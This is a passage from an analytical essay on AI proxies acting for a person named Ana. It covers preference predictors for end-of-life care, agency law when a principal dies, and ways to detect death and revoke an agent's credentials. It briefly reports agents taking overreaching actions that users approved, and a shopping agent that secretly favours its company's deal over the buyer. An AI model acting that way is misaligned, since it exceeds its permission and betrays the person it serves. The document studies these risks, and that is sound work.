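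Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested something closer to Ana's proxy. Fifteen people aged 40 or over trained an agent to represent them in five scenarios about resuscitation, from a treatable infection to having weeks to live while the family disagrees. Participants and agent agreed 86.7% of the time. But people entered their preferences in a form at the start of each round, so the agent was predicting someone who had just told it what mattered to them, which is much easier than working from old emails. (The project page NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* also gives 86.7% for an early prototype, apparently from the same test.)

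The sample of fifteen people is also very small. If agreement varied between participants with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval around the 86.7% figure would run from about 78% to 95%. That figure cannot be compared with the 68% from the 2006 review, which came from different people answering different questions.

Even at 70%, a predictor could be useful alongside a relative. Suppose a relative is right 68% of the time and a predictor 70%, their errors are independent, and the patient is equally likely to want or refuse the treatment. If both say "refuse", the chance that they are right is

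(0.68 × 0.70) / (0.68 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.30) = 83%.

If they disagree, the chance that the predictor is right is

(0.32 × 0.70) / (0.32 × 0.70 + 0.68 × 0.30) = 52%.

A predictor this accurate can support a relative's judgment but gives almost no reason to overrule it. In practice, the predictor and the relative probably make some of the same errors, so the chance that they are right when they agree would be lower than 83%.

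Another limitation of all these tests, which more participants wouldn't fix, is that they compare predictions with what people say about imaginary situations while they have capacity. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept in their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), that nobody can check a prediction with a patient who has lost capacity. Patients who recover can be asked, but the illness may have changed their views. Predictions by relatives have the same problem, so Earp and colleagues think the fair test is to compare the methods with each other.

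### Does matching the choice respect the person?

Some critics think a correct prediction could still fail to respect the patient, because it might rest on the wrong reasons. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. The model might correctly predict that a particular patient would refuse it, but she would never have thought her takeaway orders were relevant to that choice.

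Earp and colleagues reply that we don't hold relatives to this standard. If Grandpa has said that he wants no treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, it helps to know that, even if nobody knows his reasons. This is a good reply to the demand that software understand a patient's reasons, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about horror films, because Grandpa's family is relying on something he said about treatment.

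Reasons also matter in practice. As with Margo's directive, a refusal based on fear of pain loses much of its force if doctors can control the pain. If Ana's family has only a prediction that she would refuse a feeding tube, they can't check whether her reason still applies.

The critic Marco Annoni thinks that even matching a patient's reasons wouldn't be enough to respect their autonomy. According to Marchegiani, Annoni argues that autonomy involves taking part in a decision as well as getting the right outcome. Earp and colleagues agree that respecting someone's autonomy takes more than satisfying their preferences, but they think that respect comes in degrees, and that a P4 provides some of it by drawing on the patient's own recorded words. Annoni answers that the patient must have expressed the preference through a specific act of self-determination, such as signing a directive, and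 not just by complaining about hospitals for years.

Annoni seems right about the grumbling. But an unconscious patient can't take part in the decision, whoever makes it, and a relative's guess isn't an act of self-determination by the patient. If Ana left no instruction, her doctors have to rely on somebody's guess or on her best interests, so the objection is no reason to ignore a good prediction.

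It is also unclear what a P4 should predict. A team that tried to build a resuscitation predictor, writing on a BMJ blog, had to ask whether to train it on the decision in a patient's record or on the one the patient would have wanted. Earp and colleagues now say that a P4 should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, so if a fear of needles would have made someone refuse a drip, the P4 shouldn't recommend refusing it. This is sensible for needles, but somebody has to decide which of a patient's fears don't count. The accuracy figures are also weaker evidence for a P4 with this aim, because they measure how often a system matches what people actually chose.

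### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani's main objection is that a P4 is either unnecessary or unhelpful:

1. Either the patient's text contains evidence that bears directly on the decision, or it doesn't.
2. If it does, the family would do better to read that evidence. They could see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, all of which fine-tuning strips away.
3. If it doesn't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training, which are the kind of population averages that the P4 was meant to replace.

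The second case is more dangerous because the model still produces an answer, and nobody can trace that answer to its source. The answer might also imitate the patient's style. A family that reads "please just let me go" in the patient's usual phrasing may find it very hard to treat the words as a guess.

Marchegiani proposes a *patient preference retriever* instead. It would search the patient's text for passages related in meaning to the medical question and quote them, both for and against, with dates and links to the originals. The family and doctors would weigh the passages. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because a search for remarks about illness could also reveal an affair or a friend's secrets.

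The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because hints that settle nothing individually can also be evidence of what someone would choose when taken together. Ana may never have mentioned feeding tubes, but she may have written about her mother's last year, how much she enjoys eating with her family, and how she hated being washed by a nurse. A predictor might combine a few hundred such remarks better than a tired grandson could. Marchegiani concedes in a note that whether it does is an empirical question, and adds that researchers should test P4s against retrievers as well as relatives.

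Part of the objection also applies only to fine-tuning. A model that reads the dated text directly can cite the passages behind its prediction. Marchegiani doubts that years of someone's messages would fit into a model's input, but a search could select the relevant passages first. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 citing an email from June 1990 in which John told Jack that he would never want to be kept alive in a state like that of Jack's father after a stroke. Since a language model can invent such an email, the family would need to see the original. A trustworthy predictor therefore needs a retriever, whether or not retrieval replaces prediction altogether.

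### How old the text may be

In 2024, Earp and colleagues wrote that developers should honour a patient's request to leave some of their writing out of a P4, such as social media posts more than ten years old. In their 2026 reply, they add that a P4 can include text from the last few weeks, so it could be more current than a directive signed years earlier or the knowledge of a relative who has been out of touch.

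Recent text is clearly an advantage after a sudden event like a car crash, but with dementia it can either help or mislead. The P4 is supposed to predict what Ana would want if she had capacity, and her latest messages may date from after she lost it, or from a long period when nobody could be sure. If the developers leave those messages out, they may miss a real change of mind, and if they include them, the model may learn from her confusion. It would be reasonable to make two predictions, one from the text written before the first signs of decline and one from all of it, and to tell the family if they differ.

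Older statements can also outweigh newer ones because there are more of them. Marchegiani describes a woman who belonged for most of her life to a church that condemns withdrawing life support, and who often repeated its teaching. Lately she has told a close friend that she has doubts, while still telling her family what they expect to hear. A fine-tuned model would probably repeat the church's view. If she made 400 statements for it and five against, developers would have to weight each of the five 80 times as heavily to balance them, and they would first have to know that those five mattered. Favoring recent statements wouldn't solve this, because she is expressing both views in the same month.

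Even a perfect record of what Ana thought while she was well might not show what she would think once she was ill. Relatives' predictions and advance directives have the same problem.

### Approving a predictor in advance

Ana could deal with some of these problems by checking the predictor while she has capacity. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to correct. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, in *Beyond presumed autonomy*, propose a *P4-assisted living will*. People would formally consent to using a P4 and later confirm that the result still fits their values as these change.

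Approving particular answers is different from approving the predictor. If Ana reads, understands and signs "no feeding tube after a severe stroke", she has made that decision herself, and it hardly matters that software wrote the draft. If she approves the predictor, she is trusting it with questions she has never seen, much as she would trust a friend she named as her surrogate.

A short test only partly justifies that trust. If the predictor gets 20 out of 20 test questions right, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, since a predictor with that error rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Medical emergencies may also be unlike the questions on the test. If the company later replaces the underlying model, she would have to test the predictor again, because her approval was based on the old model.

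Ana should also answer each question before she sees the prediction, because people tend to accept what software shows them. Yan's participants, for example, approved most of their agent's overreaching actions. Disagreements between her answers and the predictions are useful because each one shows either that the predictor is wrong or that she hasn't made up her mind.

One objection is that someone willing to do all this could just write a directive. Mertes, another critic, argues that a directive is simpler and would do the job more efficiently. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write one, and they cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead influences end-of-life decisions. But people who never get round to writing a directive may not get round to testing a predictor either, and doctors who overlook a directive could also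 overlook a P4. A better argument for the P4 is that no directive covers everything. Ana's own answers should settle the questions she answered, and the predictor is useful for the rest.

An AI proxy could matter most to people who have nobody to decide for them. Six of the 15 participants in Sim and colleagues' study couldn't name a person they would trust to do so. One role participants imagined for the agent was a proxy whose decisions a human must approve.

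### A predicted wish and an instruction

When Ana signs a refusal of treatment, she changes what her doctors may do, whereas a prediction that she would have signed one only gives them evidence of her wishes. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler quote, make this distinction when they call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Similarly, even if an estate agent is 99% sure that Ana would accept an offer on her house, the house remains hers until she accepts.

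Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for ranking instructions above predictions. The first is that an instruction is better evidence, because it records a preference the patient formed. This is usually true, but it could fail if the instruction were 15 years old and the predictor had read everything since. The second is that an instruction is an act of will, which doesn't depend on accuracy. Even if a predictor improved from 70% to 99% accuracy, its prediction still wouldn't be a decision Ana had made.

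A valid directive that clearly covers the situation should normally override a conflicting prediction. Otherwise anyone with a good enough model of Ana could cancel what she signed. The prediction can still help people interpret vague wording, as Mrs. Cornel's conversations helped the Dutch court, and it can prompt them to check whether the person later changed their mind. Someone who thinks we respect people's choices only because people usually know what is good for them would disagree. On that view, a sufficiently accurate prediction could outweigh an old directive, because it would be better evidence of what is good for the person.

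Ana can also decide in advance how much authority a prediction will have. She might write, "If my directive doesn't cover the situation, follow my predictor unless my representative objects." The prediction would then fill in the details of her own instruction, and a doctor could point to her signature. Without such a clause, even an excellent prediction is only evidence for the people who have to decide.

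If Ana has the stroke and never gave an instruction about feeding tubes, her proxy should send her representative what she wrote on related subjects, with the dates. It can add a prediction of what she would choose, labelled as one, and say how often its predictions were right when she tested it. It shouldn't write "Ana refuses a feeding tube", because she never refused one.

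## When the law ends an agent's authority

A proxy needs Ana's permission to spend her money, however well it predicts her wishes, and that permission can end. Courts and legislatures worked out the rules for human agents such as housekeepers, brokers and solicitors, and they have never fully agreed on what happens when the principal dies.

### Actual and apparent authority

In common law, agency begins with consent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, the principal must show that they want the agent to act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent must agree. The agent then owes the principal loyalty and must follow their lawful instructions.

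An agent has *actual authority* to bind its principal if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the act. An order Ana gave in January therefore authorises a purchase in June only if the agent still reasonably believes, when it buys, that she wants it.

*Apparent authority* rests on what third parties reasonably believe because of the principal's conduct, and it can outlast actual authority. In *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, Higgins gives the example of a collector who authorises a friend to bid up to £75 for a table at an auction, and writes to tell the auctioneers. The day before the sale, the friend gets a letter cancelling the arrangement because the collector has found a similar table elsewhere. The friend bids anyway and wins the table for £40. The collector has to pay because nobody told the auctioneers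 about the cancellation.

Ana could end up in the collector's position. If her shop has filled her proxy's orders for three years and she has always paid, she may still have to pay for an order the proxy places by mistake a week after she tells it to stop, so she should tell the shop too.

### How authority ends while the principal is alive

Ana can revoke an agent's authority at any time by telling the agent, even if she agreed not to. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. This fits the common view that people can release others from promises made to them. A precommitment might lead Ana's proxy to hold her cake order overnight. But if the proxy were legally her agent, she could revoke its authority at eleven that night, despite her agreement that afternoon.

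Appointing a new agent doesn't necessarily end the old one's authority. Under the Virginia Code, a *power of attorney*, a document in which someone authorises another person to act for them, stays in force when its author signs a new one, unless the new document revokes it. It also doesn't lapse just because years have passed. If the same rules applied to software and Ana switched to another company's proxy without cancelling the first, both could be entitled to buy her groceries.

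Under the Restatement, authority also ends, without Ana saying anything, when a change in circumstances should lead the agent to reasonably conclude that she would no longer consent. This is agency law's closest equivalent to a rule about outdated preferences. If Ana loses interest in her charity without telling the agent, it may keep paying, because it has no reason to think she has changed her mind. But if the agent learns that the charity's director has stolen the donations, it should stop and ask her.

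The test is what the agent *should* conclude, so an honest failure to notice is no excuse. Software could have trouble meeting this standard, since the models in the HorizonBench experiments often missed what an event implied.

If Ana loses the capacity to do a particular act herself, her agent loses the authority to do it for her. It might lose the authority to sell her house but keep the authority to buy her food. This happens only once the agent has notice that her loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has found she lacks capacity, so temporary confusion on a bad evening or from a urinary infection wouldn't be enough.

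The drawback of this threshold is that an agent could keep its authority through months of undiagnosed decline.

### A death that nobody has reported

Under the older common-law rule, the principal's death ended the agent's authority immediately, whether or not anyone knew. Chest of Books' *By Death Of Principal*, from an old legal treatise, explains that agency is a personal relation that depends on both people being alive. An agent who kept collecting money for a dead principal therefore earned no commission on it, according to Chest of Books' *Discharge Of Contract Of Agency*.

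Under the Restatement's gentler rule, the principal's death ends the agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it. The death also ends authority with respect to a third party who has notice. Montana adopted a similar rule in 1895. Under the current version, in Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023), revocation, death and incapacity end an agency only as to people who have notice.

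In California, the principal's death ends the agency, but a genuine transaction still binds the heirs if the person dealing with the agent had no actual knowledge of the death, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The same applies to revocation and incapacity. For powers of attorney, Public.Law's *Probate Code section 4304* also protects the agent. The principal's death doesn't end the authority of an agent who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of it, and the agent's acts bind the principal's successors.

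"Notice" and "actual knowledge" can lead to different results. In American agency law, people generally have notice of a fact if they have reason to know it, even if they haven't inferred it. A shopkeeper who has left a letter about Ana's funeral unopened on the counter might have notice of her death without actual knowledge of it.

One can argue for the older rule that authority comes from the principal's consent and control, that a dead person can exercise neither, and that heirs shouldn't have to pay for something that nobody with a right to their money ordered. But if the estate never had to pay for orders placed after a death, a careful shop might want proof that the customer was alive before it accepted any order from an agent. Ana's family will hear of her death before her shop does and can tell the shop, which seems a good reason to prefer the newer rule, at least for everyday purchases.

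The choice of rule affects Ana's monthly gift. She died on the 3rd, and the gift was due on the 15th. Under the Restatement, a human agent who learned of her death only on the 20th would still have had actual authority to make the payment. Under the older rule, that authority would have ended when she died, twelve days before the payment.

### Who pays when the agent didn't know

Judges distributed the loss differently in two English cases. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man had let a tradesman know that his wife could buy on his credit. He became insane, and while he was in a mental home she ordered boots and shoes and didn't pay for them. After he recovered, the tradesman sued him.

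As Higgins recounts, all three appeal judges made the husband pay the tradesman, but for different reasons. Lord Justice Brett thought the husband's insanity had ended his wife's authority, but that when one of two innocent people must suffer, it should be the one whose representation caused the trouble. Lord Justice Cotton found it unnecessary to decide whether her authority had ended, because the husband remained liable until the tradesman had notice of the insanity. Lord Justice Bramwell thought insanity short of dementia didn't end her authority.

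In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), a firm of solicitors was defending a client in a defamation case and didn't know that he had become insane. The court held that his insanity had ended their authority, and it ordered them to pay the other side's wasted costs. It relied on an older rule that anyone who claims to act for another person implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so, even if they honestly don't know that it has ended.

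Higgins thinks the confusion comes largely from using "authority" to mean both the agent's permission to act and its power to commit the principal. If Ana's agent bought something without permission, that is mainly a matter between Ana and the agent. The shop needs to know whether the agent still had the power to make Ana, or her estate, pay.

### Powers that survive incapacity or death

A *durable power of attorney* remains valid after the principal loses capacity. Under the Restatement, a written document can make an agent's authority continue through incapacity or begin with it. Without one, an agent loses authority just when the principal most needs help with bills and care.

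Any power of attorney ends when the principal dies, but incapacity ends only those that aren't durable, according to Counsel Stack's *Termination of Power of Attorney or Agent's Authority*, which gives Alabama's version of a widely adopted uniform act. Ana could therefore give her grandson a durable power to manage her money if she develops dementia, but he couldn't use it after her death to pay for her funeral.

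A *power given as security* can survive death as well. Suppose Ana borrows $5,000 from a friend and gives the friend the power to sell her car if she doesn't repay the loan. This power exists to protect the friend's interests, so Ana can't simply revoke it, and it continues after her death if the debt does. Judges in older cases called it a power "coupled with an interest".

Ana could use the same device to keep her donations going only if she owed the charity something, such as money promised in an enforceable pledge that still bound her estate. A wish to keep giving doesn't create a debt, and her proxy has no interest of its own for the power to protect.

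Civil-law countries, whose private law rests mainly on codes, also usually end an agency at death, with exceptions. According to the law firm Alburo Alburo and Associates Law Offices, the Philippine Supreme Court held in *San Miguel Foods v. Alova* in May 2025 that anything an agent does after the principal's death is void from the start, apart from two exceptions in the Civil Code. The first covers agencies set up for the common interest of principal and agent, or for a third person who has accepted the benefit. The second protects people who deal in good faith with an agent who doesn't know of the death.

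French law has a mandate that begins at death, the *mandat à effet posthume*. Someone can appoint a person or company to manage all or part of their estate for named heirs if there is a serious and legitimate reason, such as an heir who is too young to run the family business. The mandate must be in a notarised document and normally lasts no more than two years, or five in certain cases, unless a judge extends it. The authority comes from the dead person's consent, but the manager has to serve the heirs, so Ana couldn't use it just to have her old routines carried on.

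### Why a proxy isn't a legal agent

All these rules assume that the agent is a person or an organisation with legal rights and duties. According to the Restatement's commentary, which Powell quotes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a computer program can't be a principal or an agent, and programs are "at present" instruments of the people who use them.

Powell thinks this should change because the commentators had in mind programs that mechanically follow instructions, whereas newer systems can plan and deal with the unexpected. The law could recognise such systems as persons, or a system could control a limited liability company that has no human members and is itself a legal person. But if either proposal succeeded, Ana's death would still end her proxy's authority, because a principal's death ends the authority even of agents who are undoubtedly persons.

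Alternatively, the company behind the proxy could be Ana's agent. The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* considers five ways of assigning the roles and finds it hard to tell who is acting for whom, because the model's trainer, its host, the app developer and the user all influence what the model does. It concludes that the only plausible agent is the service provider, which would then have to take full responsibility for what its software does. Providers often use their terms of service to limit that responsibility.

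Almost every American state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that covers contracts made by machines. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each one. Despite the name, the official comments describe such a program as a tool. Its acts bind its user, whether or not any human looked at the transaction.

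The drafters of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left it to courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says that 49 states have adopted the act and that today's shopping agents can probably bind their users under it.

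### An order on the day after Ana's death

Suppose Ana dies on Wednesday night. On Thursday at nine, her proxy orders $80 of groceries as usual, and the shop's computer confirms the order a second later. Does her estate have to pay?

A court could treat the proxy like a human agent. If neither the proxy nor the shop has heard about the death, the estate has to pay under both the Restatement and the California code. If the proxy has read an email from the hospital but the shop has heard nothing, actual authority has ended, but apparent authority may continue because the shop still has good reason to think the order is Ana's. The estate would probably have to pay here too, and might complain to the company behind the proxy. If the shop knew that Ana was dead, the estate would owe nothing.

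Under the older rule, the estate wouldn't have to pay in any of these cases. The shop could try to recover its loss from the agent, as the plaintiff did in *Yonge v Toynbee*, but the software has no money, so the shop would have to argue that the company had vouched for the order.

Alternatively, a court could treat the proxy as Ana's instrument, which would make the order her own act. The electronic-transactions act leaves the substance of contract law unchanged, so it doesn't settle on its own whether she can place the order on Thursday. An online order is usually an offer, which the shop accepts when it confirms. *Offer Termination by Operation of Law* (2020) quotes the rule from the Restatement of Contracts that nobody can accept an offer once the person who made it has died. According to Oregon Realtors, this holds even if the other side doesn't know of the death.

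So if Ana's proxy had sent the order on Wednesday afternoon and the shop had confirmed it on Thursday, the offer would have lapsed overnight. An order first sent on Thursday looks even weaker, because Ana was no longer alive to make the offer. Either way there is no contract, although the shop did nothing wrong. The estate would presumably have to return the food or pay for what the family had eaten.

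The two approaches therefore disagree in the most likely case, in which nobody has heard that Ana has died. This matters little for groceries, but if the proxy had bought $20,000 of shares and the price then fell, the choice of approach could decide whether Ana's heirs or the seller took the loss. If the price rose instead, the heirs would have a motive to argue that the purchase was valid, and the seller to argue that it wasn't.

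The rule that an offer lapses when the person who made it dies also has critics. A Kentucky case, *New Headley Tobacco Warehouse Co. v. Gentry's Ex'r*, quotes the objection that modern contract law goes by what people appear to agree to and no longer requires an actual meeting of minds. On that reasoning, the shop should be able to accept an offer that still looks open. A court persuaded by this argument might make the estate pay even if the court treated the proxy as an instrument.

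The shop might also argue that the estate is now the tool's user, since the act counts an estate as a "person" and, under its comments, whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. This argument seems weak on the first Thursday, when nobody acting for the estate has done anything with the proxy. It would be much stronger a month later if the executor knew about the proxy and had left it running.

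Whether the estate has to pay can also depend on how Ana arranged her deliveries. If she had signed up for a weekly box directly with the shop, she would have made a contract while she was alive, and existing contracts usually bind a person's estate. The estate might then have to pay for a loaf in the box, but not for the same loaf if her proxy ordered it after she died.

No court appears to have ruled on an AI agent that kept acting after its user died. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two decisions from 2024 that come closest. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which fits the view that software is an instrument. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI tools for screening job applicants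 had acted as the employer's agent, which fits the view that the provider is the agent. In both disputes, the party using the software still existed and could be held responsible for it.

Treating the proxy as if it were an agent seems fairer for everyday shopping, because judges designed the agency rules for people who rely on someone acting for somebody else. The rules also give the family a reason to report the death promptly, but they have a serious gap when the agent is software.

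### Where the comparison breaks down

Under the Restatement, a principal's death ends an agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it, but it is unclear what it means for a program to have notice. It could mean that a message about the death has passed through the software, or that a person at the company that runs it has read one. If software could not have notice of anything, no message the proxy received would end its authority, and whether it could still deal with a given shop would depend on whether that shop knew of the death. It makes most sense to ask what a human assistant would have concluded from the same messages, so a proxy that has read three letters of condolence should count as having notice.

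California's test has a similar problem on the shop's side. If the shop's computer takes and confirms the order, perhaps nobody there has actual knowledge of Ana's death, even if the shop's customer database contains a notice of it.

Scholars who compare AI agents with human ones mostly discuss living principals, but their objections to the comparison also apply after a principal dies. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) finds that lawyers use implied authority to fill gaps in instructions, while developers train models to respect people's values. But unlike a human agent, software doesn't agree to serve anyone, and it can't be sued or lose its savings.

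Riedl and Desai think that computer scientists have also neglected loyalty and third parties. A shopping agent might pick a $450 item over an identical one at $425 because its company has a deal with the seller. The buyer may never find out, and won't if they have died. The company may also earn fees as long as the proxy stays active, so it has some incentive not to look hard for signs that a customer has died.

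They are less worried about mistaken purchases, because a card company can often reverse a payment if the principal believes the agent exceeded its authority. This safeguard is useful while Ana reads her statements, but after her death somebody with access to her account has to notice and dispute the charge.

Kolt argues more broadly that the usual methods for managing people, such as rewarding good work, monitoring what they do and punishing disloyalty, may be ineffective for AI systems whose decisions are hard to interpret and that act at great speed and scale. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and settle who is liable. Monitoring is even harder after the principal dies.

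*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that engineers should treat agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet by technical means, and that the law should not be applied directly to software. This avoids the question of whether a proxy can "have notice". The notice rule is meant to stop an agent from creating new obligations once there is good reason to think its principal is dead, and developers can build a proxy that stops at that point. But if the proxy fails to stop and orders groceries, a court would still need some other basis for deciding who pays for them.

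### Revoking authority at machine speed

Software has one advantage over a human agent in that someone else can cut it off. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that a proxy's access to an account is valid only while the user continues to authorise it. Revoking that authorisation should cancel the proxy's credentials (the digital keys that let it log in or pay) and stop any queued actions, without closing the account. This would let Ana's family stop the purchases and still see what she had bought.

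Stopping a proxy may be harder if it has passed work to other programs. According to Blycha and colleagues, Kolt warns that ending an AI agent may mean dealing separately with each of its sub-agents, and that shutting one down can be very disruptive where a lot depends on it. Blycha and colleagues add that revocation ends only actual authority. An agent may deal with many businesses within seconds, faster than ordinary notices can reach them, so the principal remains at risk of being bound by the agent's dealings with each business until that business learns of the revocation.

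Their proposed remedy is a register of AI agents, linked to the people responsible for them. When someone revokes an agent's authority, the system cancels the agent's credentials and any it has passed to sub-agents. It also notifies the businesses the agent deals with, whose software then refuses the agent's orders. The system records when the revocation happened and when each business received the notice, which would help a court decide who should bear a loss that occurred between those times. Credentials also expire, so if they last 24 hours, a business that misses the notice can keep relying on a revoked one for a day at most.

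This would largely solve the auctioneer's problem from Higgins's example. It would do less for Ana's estate, because somebody has to send the revocation and Ana can't. If the credentials renew automatically, their expiry won't protect the estate either, since the proxy will get a new set every morning. Blycha and colleagues also acknowledge that an entry in the register would count as notice to businesses outside the scheme only if legislators made it so. Until they do, a shop that has never heard of the register could still fill Thursday's order and bill the estate.

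## How a proxy can learn of a death or loss of capacity, and who takes over

The losses would be small if Ana's proxy found out quickly that she had died, whichever rule a court applied to Thursday's groceries. But the proxy won't find out from its ordinary work, because its password still works and the shop still accepts her card and confirms the order.

### No signal arrives

Bucci's draft for a standards group, *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, uses the term "ghost execution" for cases where valid credentials keep authorising actions after the reason for them has ended. Software usually checks someone's authority when it issues a credential or opens a session, and after that it mostly checks that the credential is still valid.

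Other organisations may know about the death, but they have no standard way to tell the proxy. Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe (2026), in *The Unfinished Digital Estate*, edited a report for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used standards for logging in to websites. They found no defined protocol through which a company could get notice that a user had died or lost capacity. Three things are missing:

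- a standard way to record who may act for someone, and changes such as a death or the appointment of an executor
- a trustworthy way for one system to ask another whether a person has died or lost capacity, and to withdraw the answer if it was wrong
- delegation that takes effect on death or incapacity and works across different companies

Death certificates are also slow, taking 10 to 12 business days to issue, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Why digital estates need standards, and why we need them now* (2026). In that time, Ana's proxy would place two or three more grocery orders.

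National identity systems come closest to supplying a signal. Flanagan and colleagues describe MOSIP, an open-source platform that governments can adopt. It connects to the civil register, so a bank that has already verified a customer's identity can confirm the customer's death from an official source. Some organizations can receive death notices directly if the law allows it. But people fake deaths, relatives leave deaths unreported, and courts sometimes declare missing people dead, so MOSIP lets officials revoke a death notice. A proxy should also treat a notice as revocable, and shouldn't delete Ana's records or close her accounts because of a first notice.

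MOSIP stops at the notice. It leaves the question of who gets the dead person's accounts to the companies, the nominees and local law.

### Checking authority when the proxy acts

Bucci wants systems to check authority both when they grant access and at the moment of each action. Before Ana's card paid the charity, the system would have to establish that she still approved of the payment, and it would refuse by default if it couldn't. Designers could make exceptions, for instance where refusing would be more dangerous than continuing, but would have to justify them in advance.

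The check needs some information about Ana herself. Bucci calls this the "subject agency state" and proposes five values, each with its own response:

| State of the person | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Accepts new instructions |
| Temporarily unavailable | Continues with the earlier instructions |
| Impaired | Does only what the person authorised in advance for this state, and holds new instructions |
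| Unresponsive | Passes authority to the representative the person named |
| Permanently incapacitated | Works under that representative, guided by the person's earlier wishes |

Death isn't on the list, oddly, though a dead principal would presumably pass through "unresponsive" first.

The principle is sound, but a check can only use what somebody has recorded. If nobody has reported Ana's death, her status will still be "normal" on Thursday and the payment will go through. Bucci answers that a missing signal should count as information, so the system would have to reason about Ana's silence.

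Applying the same checks to every action would also backfire. Bucci expects people who face constant requests for confirmation to grant broad permissions just to stop the requests, and therefore recommends stricter checks for actions with more serious consequences. Buying a loaf of bread might require a sign of life from the last few months, while transferring $20,000 might require one from today.

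The check is harder to apply when agents pass tasks to other agents. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) describes how an agent that books a trip may pass the task to a travel agent's software, which passes it to a hotel's. The later agents may not know who the user is. If so, they wouldn't know that a notice of Ana's death applied to their task, and her own proxy, or the company behind it, would have to forward them an order to stop.

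### The tools people have now

Google's Inactive Account Manager acts after an account has been inactive for a period the user chooses, which can be 3, 6, 12 or 18 months. Google warns the user by phone message and email a month before the period ends. When it ends, Google notifies up to ten people the user has chosen, who can download the data the user selected. A death certificate doesn't trigger this process, according to the Digital Death Directory's *Google* entry.

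According to Google's *About Inactive Account Manager*, the company looks at sign-ins, recent activity, use of Gmail and check-ins from Android phones to tell whether an account is still in use. A proxy that signs in every morning to answer Ana's mail might produce several of these signals and make her account look active for years after her death. Any test based on inactivity should therefore count only signs of activity that the proxy couldn't have produced, such as Ana's voice on the phone.

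Apple relies on documents. A Legacy Contact needs the death certificate and an access key that the user created in advance, and then gets access for a limited time. Apple still withholds some things, including saved passwords and payment information, so the contact may have trouble finding the dead person's other accounts. As a precaution, Apple also emails the account that someone has asked to open, so Ana can object if she is alive. If she is dead, her proxy may be the only one reading her mail, and this message could be the first clear sign of her death that it gets, so it should not treat the message as routine.

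Facebook introduced legacy contacts in the United States in 2015. Facebook's *Adding a Legacy Contact* (2015) explained that the contact could pin a post to the dead person's profile and, with permission, download an archive of their posts and photos. The contact still can't log in as the user or read their messages, according to the Digital Death Directory's *Facebook* entry from May 2026. Users can also choose to have Facebook delete the account.

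None of these tools was built to stop an agent that is still spending money. The shortest wait Google offers is three months. A proxy that waited that long to stop would place 13 grocery orders at $80 each and send three $200 gifts, for a total of $1,640.

### What a month's silence proves

A shorter wait would save money but raise more false alarms. Some illustrative numbers show how many.

Suppose that principals like Ana have a 1% chance of dying in any year, and that a living principal is silent for a whole month in 0.5% of months. Out of 120,000 such people, about 100 die in an average month, and about 600 of the living are silent for some other reason. So after a month's silence, the chance that the principal is dead is

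(0.01/12) / (0.01/12 + 0.005) ≈ 100/700 ≈ 14%.

Six out of seven silent principals are alive. They may be travelling, have lost their phone, or have switched to another company's proxy. Some will be in hospital, which is a good reason to look into the silence.

The chance that a silent principal has died depends heavily on the person. If the yearly chance of death is 10%, a month's silence puts the chance of death at about 63%. If instead the principal goes quiet in 5% of months, the chance is under 2%. A proxy with years of Ana's messages could estimate how often she goes quiet much better than it could with a general rule.

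Waiting for a second month helps less than it would if each month's silence were independent of the last, because whatever kept someone quiet in June often continues into July. If silences were independent, only three of the 120,000 would be alive and silent for both months, and the chance of death would rise to 97%.

It is usually better to ask. Suppose the proxy phones and texts all 700 silent people, and 80% of the living ones answer within a week. That leaves 120 living people and 100 dead ones, so 45% of those who haven't answered are dead. A call to a relative would settle most of these cases.

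### Stopping too early and stopping too late

Let p be the chance that Ana is dead, E the harm of stopping if she is alive, and L the harm of continuing if she is dead. Stopping does less expected harm when pL > (1 − p)E, which means when

p > E / (E + L).

Pausing the monthly gift would do little harm if Ana were alive, because the charity would get its money a few weeks late. If that harm is 5 units and the harm of giving away her estate's money is 200, the threshold is 5/205, or about 2%, so a month's silence is more than enough to pause the gift. Stopping the groceries could leave her without food if she is alive and housebound, so E is set at 300. If she is dead, the loss is $80 of food, so the threshold is 79%. At 14%, the proxy should keep ordering and ask the driver whether anyone comes to the door.

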